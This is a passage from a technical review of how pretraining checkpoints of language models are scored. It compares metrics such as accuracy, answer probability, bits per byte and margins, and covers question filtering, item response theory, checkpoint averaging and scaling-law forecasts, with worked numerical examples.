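| Accuracy | 1 if p(c) is the highest, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer probability | p(c) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | −log₂ p(c) ÷ bytes in the answer | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Relative probability | p(c) ÷ sum over all options | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Margin over the best wrong answer | log p(c) − log of the highest p(w) | −0.41 | −0.92 |
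| Margin over the average wrong answer | log p(c) − mean of log p(w) | 1.12 | 0.43 |

The later checkpoint scores better on answer probability and bits per byte, but worse on relative probability and both margins. It has learned that the name of a gas should come next, so all four gases have become more probable. But oxygen, a wrong answer, is now further ahead of carbon dioxide, the correct one, than before. A metric that ignores the wrong answers improves anyway, which can be mistaken for progress on the question.

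Accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. If oxygen had fallen to 0.10 while carbon dioxide rose to 0.12, accuracy would have gone from 0 to 1. A steady improvement in bits per byte therefore doesn't show when, or whether, accuracy will rise.

Relative probability has a different weakness, since it depends on which wrong options the test includes. If oxygen were replaced with an option that had a probability of 0.001, the earlier checkpoint's relative probability would be 0.69 instead of 0.34, even though the model would be the same.

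The two margins can also have opposite signs. The margin over the best wrong answer is positive only when the model picks the correct answer, so it works as a continuous version of accuracy. The margin over the average wrong answer is positive for both checkpoints, even though both give the highest probability to oxygen, a wrong answer, because helium's very low probability pulls the average down.

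### Correcting for length and for familiar answers

Evaluators often correct the probabilities before calculating a score. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters removes the advantage of short answers.

A model may also favour an answer because it is a common word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the answer's probability with and without the question:

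PMI(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a)

Suppose that without the question, the earlier checkpoint gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.001, oxygen 0.004, nitrogen 0.002 and helium 0.001. Adding the question makes carbon dioxide 80 times as probable, oxygen 30 times, nitrogen 15 times and helium 5 times. Carbon dioxide has the highest PMI, so it counts as the model's answer. But PMI can favour oddly worded options. An option whose probability rose 1,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, would score higher than carbon dioxide even though it remained very unlikely.

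Researchers can combine each correction with each metric. Qian and colleagues do this by correcting the log-probabilities and then converting them back with the exponential function. For the earlier checkpoint, this gives:

| Metric | No correction | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer probability | 0.08 | 0.83 | 80 |
| Relative probability | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

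The corrected values are no longer the model's real probabilities. 0.83 is the 14th root of 0.08, or roughly the average probability per character. With PMI, the "answer probability" is a ratio of 80, so a few questions with very large ratios could dominate the benchmark average.

### The Oslo comparison

Qian and colleagues tested these options, along with other parts of the evaluation setup, on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and the team evaluated it at 11 checkpoints. All the models had the same architecture and training settings, so models in the same language differed only in their training corpus. For each language, four corpora were native web text and the other two or three were machine translations from English.

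The evaluation covered 80 tasks and eight settings. To grade an option, the team compared pairs of setups that were identical except for that one setting. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the option won, averaged over monotonicity, non-randomness and ranking consistency. The table shows the results for the small models:

| Setting | Options | Best option for small models | Win rate |
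|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy, answer probability, relative probability | Answer probability | 93% |
| Format | Cloze, multiple choice, hybrid | Cloze | 76% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | None, five | Five | 70% |
| How the model writes answers | Most likely token each time, random sampling | Random sampling | 64% |
| Averaging | Over tasks, over categories of task | Over tasks | 56% |
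| Correction | None, per character, PMI | Per character | 55% |
| Prompts per task | One, average of several, best of several | Several | One prompt won 37% |
| Rescaling of task scores | None, relative to chance, min-max, z-score | No clear winner | |

The hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores the text of each answer. The team could test this format, relative probability and the two ways of writing answers only in Norwegian. In the other three languages, answer probability was available only with the per-character correction.

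Accuracy won 6% of its comparisons among the small models, and relative probability came between accuracy and answer probability. Each setup also had an overall score from 0 to 1, based on how it ranked on the three measures. The average score was 0.77 for setups with answer probability, 0.51 for relative probability and 0.38 for accuracy.

Random sampling may have done well for the same reason as answer probability. If a model always writes its most likely token, a small change in its probabilities has no effect until another token becomes the most likely. With sampling, the average score can change gradually. The evidence for sampling is weaker, though, because the best complete setup for written answers didn't use it.

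Accuracy worked clearly better with no rescaling, or when measured relative to chance, than with z-scores or min-max rescaling. With answer probability, the choice made almost no difference. A z-score subtracts a task's average over all models and checkpoints, then divides by the standard deviation. Min-max rescaling stretches every task to the same range. With either method, a task on which accuracy fluctuates between 24% and 26% counts as much as one on which it rises from 25% to 45%, which probably explains why both worked worse for accuracy.

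Developers don't need to test every combination of settings. Qian and colleagues combined the best option for each setting, and the resulting setup ranked sixth among the 264 available in all four languages. Its overall score was 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the best setup, which differed only in how it rescaled the scores.

The team then repeated the comparison on checkpoints of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B, which had trained on between 6 and 15 trillion tokens by the last checkpoint tested:

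| Option | Win rate, small models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |

For the larger models, answer probability still won 63% of comparisons on average, mostly because of one measure, non-randomness. It won 44% on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency, so it must have won about 93% on non-randomness to reach that average.

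Non-randomness favours answer probability partly because of how it is defined. The measure subtracts the chance level, which Qian and colleagues set at zero for answer probability. But with the per-character correction, a 14-character answer scores 0.37 even if the model gives it a probability of one in a million. A model that knows nothing about the subject can therefore score far above zero.

This problem doesn't affect the result for small models, because answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on both monotonicity and ranking consistency. For larger models, the evidence for choosing it over accuracy is weak. There were also only three larger models, which gives few rankings to compare, and they differed from the small ones in training length as well as size. The team calls the differences between small and larger models suggestive rather than conclusive.

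### Two setups that reversed a ranking

Qian and colleagues' most striking example is the pair of setups that ranked six Norwegian models almost in reverse order, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6:

| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Multiple choice |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Correction | None | Per character |
| Rescaling | Relative to chance | z-score |
| Averaging | Over categories of task | Over tasks |
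| Best corpus | MADLAD-400 (web text) | A machine-translated corpus |
| Position of MADLAD-400 | First | Last |

Setup A uses the format the study recommends for small models but the weakest metric, while setup B uses the recommended metric but the weakest format.

That combination in setup B can give a model a higher score just for learning to reply with a letter. In the multiple-choice format, answer probability is the probability of the correct letter. Suppose two models guess equally among four letters, but one gives the letters a total probability of 80% and the other 40%. Their answer probabilities will be 20% and 10%, so the first model scores twice as high even though both are guessing. Accuracy or relative probability would score them the same. This effect might explain part of the reversal, but Qian and colleagues did not test it.

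The study also can't show which of the two rankings is right. It grades setups on the shape of their curves and the stability of their rankings, and it didn't train larger models to check which corpus was better.

### When the best protocol changes during training

If the best format changes during training, a developer who uses one format throughout may mistake a change in test-taking skill for a change in ability. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's report on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes this problem on the programming test HumanEval. The developers tested checkpoints under several protocols, which across benchmarks included perplexity scoring and prompts with and without worked examples. HumanEval scores differed between protocols, and their ranking by score changed from checkpoint to checkpoint.

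One approach was to run every available protocol on each checkpoint and keep the highest score for each benchmark. The aim was to measure what the model could do under favourable conditions, regardless of how well it handled a particular format.

This maximum helps judge whether a model can do a task at all, but it makes comparisons harder. If three protocols are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 0.85 points too high on average. A model tested under three protocols would therefore have an advantage over one tested under one. The maximum can also jump when a model learns a format, as it would for Madaan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, whose multiple-choice score overtook its cloze score at around 800 billion tokens.

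Plotting a separate curve for each protocol avoids both problems. For comparisons with other models, *No Second Run* uses specified protocols instead of the maximum. Its evidence that the order changes comes from one benchmark and one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Bits per byte and decisions about data

Heineman and colleagues checked their metric against larger models. Using the DataDecide models trained on 25 corpora, they replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the usual score is the share of problems for which the model writes a working program. Bits per byte instead measures how well the model predicts the text of the reference solution.

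The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio at one billion parameters, and how often models with 150 million parameters put pairs of corpora in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
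| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

Scoring with bits per byte instead of the usual metric improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. The gains were large on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. On MBPP, the signal-to-noise ratio of the usual score was no larger than noise alone could produce among 25 equally good models, while the ratio for bits per byte was far above that level.

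However, the 95.3% on MBPP comes from ranking both the small and the large models by bits per byte. It shows that small models can predict which corpus will make a larger model better at predicting the reference solutions, but it doesn't show whether they can predict which corpus will make it solve more problems. A model could also write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference, and bits per byte would not count it.

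A stable ranking of corpora may also reflect the style of the answers. The correct endings in HellaSwag are ordinary descriptions of everyday scenes, so a corpus full of similar prose could have the lowest bits per byte at every model size. This might be why decision accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 21 points even though the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changed.

Bits per byte is closely related to answer probability with the per-character correction, the metric that did best in the Oslo comparison. When every character takes one byte, that corrected probability equals 2 to the power of minus the bits per byte. In the photosynthesis example, 2^(−0.26) is 0.83. The two metrics therefore always rank models in the same order on a single question.

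Bits per byte and answer probability can give different results over a whole benchmark because they average differently. Suppose a model scores 0.2 bits per byte on one question and 4.0 on another. If the second score improves to 3.0, the average bits per byte falls by almost a quarter, from 2.1 to 1.6, while the average answer probability rises only from 0.47 to 0.50. Bits per byte gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns very low probability, which helps on hard tasks but also makes the average more sensitive to a few badly written answers.

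### A likelihood metric that lost to accuracy

Given these results, one entry in the E2LM competition is surprising. Team Shaikespear scored MMLU-Pro by the log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length, which is almost the same metric again. According to TII, it did worse than accuracy:

| Metric | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
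| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Compliance accounts for a little over half of the drop in the total. This part of the comparison may not mean much, because the published compliance formula doesn't adjust for a metric's scale.

The drop in signal quality is harder to dismiss, because multiplying every score by a constant would not change signal quality. It may have dropped because accuracy was already very steady on this benchmark, with a signal quality of 0.93. Continuous metrics help most when a test has few questions or when models rarely answer correctly. MMLU-Pro in the cloze format has thousands of questions and gave a clear curve. The team concluded that likelihood metrics can pick up surface features of the text, and that the length of the questions and answers strongly affects early scores. Its results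 come from one benchmark, so they don't outweigh the Oslo study or the DataDecide results, but they show that a continuous metric is not always an improvement.

Two other winning teams included the wrong answers in their metrics. Team Noor used the correct answer's margin over the best wrong answer, and Team Morai used its margin over the average wrong answer. Team Morai explained its choice with an example of two models that both give the correct answer a probability of 0.6. The first also gives some plausible wrong answers a fairly high probability, while the second gives them very little. The log-probability of the correct answer is the same for both, but the second model is better at rejecting false statements.

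The teams disagreed about which wrong answers to compare with the correct one. In preliminary tests, Morai found that the average probability of the wrong answers gave a more stable signal than the highest or lowest. Noor considered the most probable wrong answer the most relevant comparison.

TII concludes that such metrics consistently detected gradual progress better than accuracy did, but the published evidence is thin. Before the team filtered the questions, Morai's metric scored 0.72, practically the same as accuracy on MMLU-var, which scored 0.717. In Noor's plots, the curves for its margin are much smoother than those for accuracy, but TII gives no competition scores for that comparison. Noor had also kept only questions on which a confidence-based score rose during training, which gave its margin an advantage in the plots.

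The photosynthesis example is the better argument for a margin, because every gas became more probable while the model got worse at choosing between them. Developers can check for this on multiple-choice tests without an extra run, since the program already calculates the log-probability of every option and can report both answer probability and a margin. If answer probability rises while the margin stays flat, the model is probably learning what answers look like rather than which one is correct.

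### Validation loss instead of a benchmark

Bits per byte on a benchmark's answers is a loss measured on a small collection of short texts. A developer could leave out the questions and measure the loss on ordinary text held back from training. This validation loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly during training.

Yagoubi and colleagues did not consider loss sufficient for early comparisons between data mixtures. They measured the losses of their web-only and knowledge-rich models on several collections of text. Each collection has its own typical range of losses, so an average over them is hard to interpret. Losses also change only slightly during training, and it isn't clear how much ability a given change represents. Early on, the loss on educational web pages barely separated the two mixtures, whereas cloze questions from MMLU separated them clearly.

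They add that a lower loss on a collection doesn't necessarily mean a higher score on the matching benchmark. Their loss curves alone can't establish this, but the gaps between the two models on other collections suggest why it could be true. A model usually predicts text better if it trained on similar text, whether or not it can use the information to answer questions.

OpenAI has argued for loss as a general measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

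OpenAI published results for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

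Using one fixed text avoids averaging over different collections, but the other objections remain, and comparing developers creates new ones. Other companies can't test their models on OpenAI's private code. Perplexity per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a shared standard would need a unit such as bits per byte. OpenAI's data compare models over several years of progress, whereas a developer choosing between two corpora may need to detect a much smaller difference after a short run.

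A model's abilities also depend on what happens after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, rose over time about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. Validation loss can't capture these later gains, so two corpora that produce the same loss could lead to finished models of different ability if one prepares the model better for later training.

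## Does selecting questions or averaging checkpoints improve the signal?

Developers can also try to get a clearer signal without changing the prompt or the metric, either by keeping only the questions that seem informative or by averaging over several checkpoints so that a chance high score at one checkpoint counts for less. Averaging usually helps a little. Reported gains from selection are larger, but they were often measured on the same models used to choose the questions, so new models may benefit less.

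### Dropping noisy subjects

Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They then rebuilt the test one subject at a time, starting with the highest ratio, and compared it with versions built in random order. Together, the top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Their decision accuracy was also 2.6 points higher, so small models ranked about eight more of the 300 pairs of corpora correctly. The same method was tried on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Six of its subtasks together beat the full set by 5 points.

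A low signal-to-noise ratio may be a sign of bad questions, but the evidence is weak. An earlier project, MMLU-Redux, found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors. Ten of them were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Two random sets of 20 subjects would share seven on average, and would share ten or more about one time in 13.

Heineman and colleagues also drew random samples of questions to see how much test size matters. All the benchmarks they tried improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than the full MMLU, and 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than the full AutoBencher. Adding questions of the same kind still reduces noise, but it can't make up for a poor benchmark.

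### How the competition teams filtered questions

In the E2LM competition, Team Morai kept the MMLU questions on which the competition's models had improved the most. It gave each question Q a score:

s(Q) = (1/6) × Σ (p_final − p_initial)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer at the last or first released checkpoint, and the sum runs over the six models that entrants could download. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 in three models and doesn't change in the other three, the question scores 0.10. The team kept the top-scoring half of the questions, aiming to remove those that were too easy or too hard. *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge* describes the removed questions as outside the models' training distribution.

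The team noticed that the filter also tended to remove questions with long answers, probably because of the formula. A model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, so even a tenfold improvement, from one in a million to one in 100,000, adds almost nothing to the score.

TII reports that this filter raised the total score from 0.72 to 0.801. Nearly all of that gain came from scientific compliance, so signal quality and ranking consistency can't have changed much overall. Compliance may have risen even if the questions the filter kept are no more scientific than the rest. The six released models had apparently all trained on the knowledge-rich mixture, so a filter that keeps the questions they learned will tend to widen their lead over the web-only model.

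Team Noor used a similar idea after screening the questions for scientific content. It fitted a straight line to each question's confidence-based score across the released checkpoints and kept only the questions whose line rose. TII does not compare scores with and without this step, so the effect on the total is unknown.

Team Shaikespear tried a filter that looks only at the text of the questions. It used GneissWeb's tools for cleaning web pages, which rate a text's quality, readability and subject matter. The default settings removed few questions, while the strict settings removed 61%:

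| Version of MMLU (cloze format) | Questions | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15,858 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.419 | 0.731 |
| Default filter | 14,925 | 0.958 | 0.823 | 0.420 | 0.729 |
| Strict filter | 6,180 | 0.956 | 0.737 | 0.396 | 0.710 |

The strict filter lowered the total slightly, and about half of the loss came from ranking consistency. That measure uses three pairs of models, so a single pair could cause a change of 0.1. More clearly, the curves stayed just as smooth with well under half of the questions.

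The team also divided each total by the number of questions, and the strict version scored 2.49 times as much per question as the original. This figure is misleading because a shorter test with the same total always scores more per question. A random sample of 6,180 questions with the same total would have scored 2.57 times as much per question.

### Questions that rise by chance

Filters like Morai's and Noor's can create a rising curve out of noise. Suppose that a benchmark has 10,000 questions and a model learns nothing about any of them over 20 checkpoints. The probability of each correct answer just fluctuates around 25%, with an independent error of 5 points (one standard deviation) at every checkpoint. About half of the questions will have a rising trend line by luck. If a developer keeps only those, their average looks like this:

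| Questions and checkpoints | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, original run | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Selected half, original run | 23.5% | 26.5% |
| Selected half, new run | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The selected half rises in almost a straight line on the original run, with a monotonicity close to 1, but the rise disappears on a new run. TII's plots show mostly rising curves for the questions Morai kept, but this kind of filter would produce such curves anyway.

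The actual filters are less extreme than this example, because the models did learn some of the answers. Morai also averaged over six models, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 2.4. So some of the rise is real, but the published scores don't show how much.

The competition's hidden data only partly check the selected questions. Signal quality is measured on the released checkpoints, which both teams had used to choose their questions. The later checkpoints affect only ranking consistency and come from the same training runs. In the compliance comparison, the model trained only on web pages was new to the entrants, but the science-trained model was probably one of the six they had downloaded. Heineman and colleagues also describe no separate test models for their 16 subjects. The text-quality filter avoids this problem because it never used the models' scores, but it brought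 no improvement.

The DataDecide models would allow a fairer test. A developer could split the 25 corpora into groups of 13 and 12, and use the small models trained on the first group to choose which subjects to keep and how many. The developer would then score the small models trained on the second group on those subjects alone, and check how well the scores predict the large models' ranking on the full MMLU or on another science test. Decision accuracy normally compares both sizes on the same questions, so it can rise simply because the remaining questions are narrower and more alike. Scoring the large models on the full test would avoid this problem.

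The selected subjects should also beat a random selection with the same number of questions. Twelve corpora make only 66 pairs, so a gain of 2.6 points would amount to fewer than two pairs. The developer would have to repeat the test over many random splits.

Some developers already use outside evidence to choose whole benchmarks. *Tucano 2 Cool* measured the signal of Portuguese tests on checkpoints of SmolLM3, another developer's model. Only three sets of Brazilian exam questions had both a signal-to-noise ratio above 4 and a Spearman correlation above 0.8. SmolLM3 saw relatively little Portuguese, so other tests might work for a model that sees more. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, kept a benchmark only if its scores were stable during training and agreed with the results after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

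### What item response theory adds

Psychologists have long studied which exam questions are worth keeping. In item analysis, a question's discrimination is the correlation between success on that question and success on the whole test. A question that strong candidates fail as often as weak ones has low discrimination.

Madaan and colleagues tested this idea by choosing questions with one group of finished models and evaluating those questions on another. When they held out the 14 best of their 70 models, how well a question discriminated among the weaker models often failed to predict how well it discriminated among the stronger ones. Some questions that no weaker model could answer were useful for comparing the stronger ones. Removing the least discriminating questions, up to 20% of the total, modestly improved standard error and monotonicity but also shifted the models' average scores.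 When they split the models at random, they found little or no benefit.

Item response theory goes further by estimating the ability of each model and the properties of each question together. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around b. On a fixed set of questions, the ability estimate works like a weighted accuracy in which each correct answer counts in proportion to a.

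Madaan and colleagues tried 100-question versions of three benchmarks from tinyBenchmarks, a project that had used the theory to pick representative questions. The seed deviation rose on all three. The last column shows what a random choice of 100 questions would give if errors on different questions were independent:

| Benchmark | Questions in full test | Seed deviation, full test (points) | Seed deviation, 100 selected (points) | Expected for 100 random (points) |
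|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.1 |

Monotonicity fell too, from 0.74 to 0.32 on GSM8K and from 0.99 to 0.84 on HellaSwag. Madaan and colleagues warned against using such subsets to compare models, in a section titled "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". Their warning is sound, but the last column suggests most of the extra noise came from having fewer questions. On HellaSwag, the selected questions were about as noisy as a random sample of the same size would be.

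### Matching the questions to the checkpoint

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses item response theory differently, by giving each checkpoint its own questions. Suppose that an early checkpoint has an ability of −2, and that two questions have a discrimination of 1.5. The easier one has a difficulty of −2, so the checkpoint has a 50% chance of getting it right. The harder one has a difficulty of 2, and the chance is only 0.25%. The checkpoint will almost certainly fail the harder question, so asking it reveals very little. Fisher information measures this:

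information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information is 0.56 for the easier question and 0.006 for the harder one, about a hundred times less. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It is 0.19 with 50 questions like the easier one, but 0.27 with 25 of each kind, because the hard questions add almost no information.

The Fluid procedure starts every checkpoint on the same question. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the checkpoint's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level. Questions get harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The procedure stops after a fixed number of questions.

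The study estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 finished base models. It tested the method on checkpoints from six training runs. None of the 102 models came from the same families as those runs, so the selection was not circular. The table averages the results over six benchmarks. Total variation is the sum of the absolute score changes between checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run. Rank distance measures how far a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests a similar ability. Lower is better for both.

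| Method | Questions per benchmark | Monotonicity | Total variation | Rank distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random questions | 100 | 0.64 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 0.69 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Ability estimate, random questions | 100 | 0.71 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| Fluid | 100 | 0.85 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Fluid | 500 | 0.88 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Accuracy, full benchmark | All | 0.85 | 23.8 | 9.1 |

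With random questions, replacing accuracy with an ability estimate greatly improved the rank distance but did little to reduce total variation. Most of the reduction in total variation came from matching the questions to the checkpoint. The tinyBenchmarks subsets varied more than random questions, which agrees with Madaan and colleagues. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Madaan and colleagues tested fixed sets of 100 questions against full benchmarks, while Fluid's advantage depends on changing the questions as the model improves.

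Fluid also avoids most faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. Its sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

The total variation figures exaggerate Fluid's gain over the full benchmarks. The full benchmarks appear to vary more than random samples of 500 questions, which score 10.2, although a larger test should be less noisy. This is probably because total variation is divided by the net change, so a run that starts and ends at nearly the same score gets a huge value even if each movement is small. A few such runs can dominate the average. Monotonicity doesn't have this problem, and on that measure Fluid leads the full benchmarks by only 0.88 to 0.85. Fluid's clearest benefit is that 100 well-chosen questions can track a run about as steadily as thousands.

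Fluid still has limits for early decisions. The formula above has no term for guessing, although a model that knows nothing can guess the answers to four-option questions and get a quarter of them right on average. Developers also need results from many models before they can use Fluid on a new benchmark. Most importantly, the study compared checkpoints within runs. Unlike Madaan and colleagues, it did not measure variation between seeds, and it did not test whether Fluid helps a developer choose the better of two corpora.

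### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints can improve the signal without changing the set of questions. Heineman and colleagues scored models by bits per byte, averaged each model's score over its final checkpoints, and used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of corpora at one billion. When they ranked the corpora by the average of all 30 benchmarks, averaging checkpoint scores at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most of the gain came from the small models, since averaging only their checkpoint scores gave 70.7%.

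Individual benchmarks gained less, about 0.2 points on average across the 20 that Heineman and colleagues list. HellaSwag gained the most, at 1.6 points, and five got slightly worse. Bits per byte already fluctuates little between checkpoints, so averaging had little noise to remove.

Averaging also helped when they stopped runs early. They used an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, giving recent checkpoints the most weight. At almost any point in training, the smoothed scores of the one-billion-parameter models predicted their final ranking better than scores from single checkpoints did. A moving average lags behind a rising curve, so it can briefly undervalue a model that has just started to improve faster.

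Checkpoints from one run tend to share the same luck, which limits the benefit. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and every pair of checkpoints has a correlation of r, the average of k checkpoints has a standard deviation of:

σ × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

Suppose that σ is 1 point and that one corpus is truly 1 point better than another. With one checkpoint from each run, a developer picks the better corpus 76% of the time. The table shows what averaging adds, assuming normally distributed errors that are independent between the two runs:

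| Correlation between checkpoints | Standard deviation, average of 5 (points) | Correct choice | Standard deviation, average of 20 (points) | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 94% | 0.22 | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 82% | 0.72 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 78% | 0.90 | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, averaging even 20 of them barely reduces the standard deviation. Averaging five runs with different seeds would reduce it to 0.45 points regardless of the correlation within each run, but training them would take five times as much compute.

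Some teams merge checkpoints by averaging their parameters instead of their scores, then test the merged model. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tried this on a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Japanese, English and code. Over the last fifth of training, the model's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and merging reduced this to 0.5 or 0.4. If the checkpoints' errors had been independent, merging only five would have brought it below 0.3. Some of the remaining variation may have been real improvement, which averaging shouldn't remove.

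Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, report larger effects. They merged the last four checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart. Monotonicity, measured with Kendall's τ, rose on 13 of 14 benchmarks, for example from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE, but fell slightly on MMLU. Merging more checkpoints didn't reliably help. On RACE, monotonicity was 0.72 with eight checkpoints and 0.48 with twelve. They argue that merging divides the variance of the noise by the number of checkpoints, but this assumes that errors are roughly independent. Neighbouring merged models also share most of their checkpoints, which smooths the curve even if it doesn't improve decisions.

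Merging checkpoints also changes the model being tested. In Nishida and colleagues' experiments, merging raised the average score and made it steadier. Wang and colleagues compare its effect to lowering the learning rate at the end of training. A merged model can therefore look further along in training than a single checkpoint from the same run, so developers should merge the same number of checkpoints, at the same spacing, for every candidate.

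## Can small or early models predict later benchmark scores?

A developer choosing between two training datasets only needs to know which will produce the better model, but deciding whether a large run is worth its cost requires a forecast of the large model's score. Such forecasts can be accurate to within a few points when the small models already score above chance and the large model uses less than ten times as much compute. They are much less reliable when the small models fail nearly every question, as they often do on mathematics and programming tests.

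Researchers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small runs and use to predict the result of a larger one.

### Predicting the loss first

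The two-step method starts with the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, because this loss falls smoothly even while accuracy is stuck at chance. It then converts the predicted loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) set out a recipe for this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, and Heineman and colleagues followed it for their own forecasts. A common version uses these two formulas:

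loss = E + A / C^α

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

C is compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, b is the lowest accuracy (usually chance), and a + b is the highest. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point.

Suppose that E is 0.2 bits per byte and that the rest of the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute. With b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.4, the formulas give:

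| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 25.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.6 | 33.9 |
| 10²¹ | 0.4 | 62.5 |
| 10²² (forecast) | 0.3 | 79.8 |

The method's weakness is that the second step can magnify an error in the first. If the large model's loss turns out to be 0.35 instead of 0.30, its accuracy will be 71.7%, eight points below the forecast.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

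Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and use a single formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the accuracy after rescaling, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, suppose small models score 55% with 10²⁰ FLOPs and 66% with 10²¹ on a four-option test. Rescaling gives Q = 0.40 and 0.547, so −log Q is 0.916 and 0.604. The tenfold increase in compute multiplied −log Q by 0.66. Another would bring it to 0.398, which means Q = 0.67 and an accuracy of about 75%.

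This formula assumes that every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, which was 20 in the main experiments. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues use the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D separately:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

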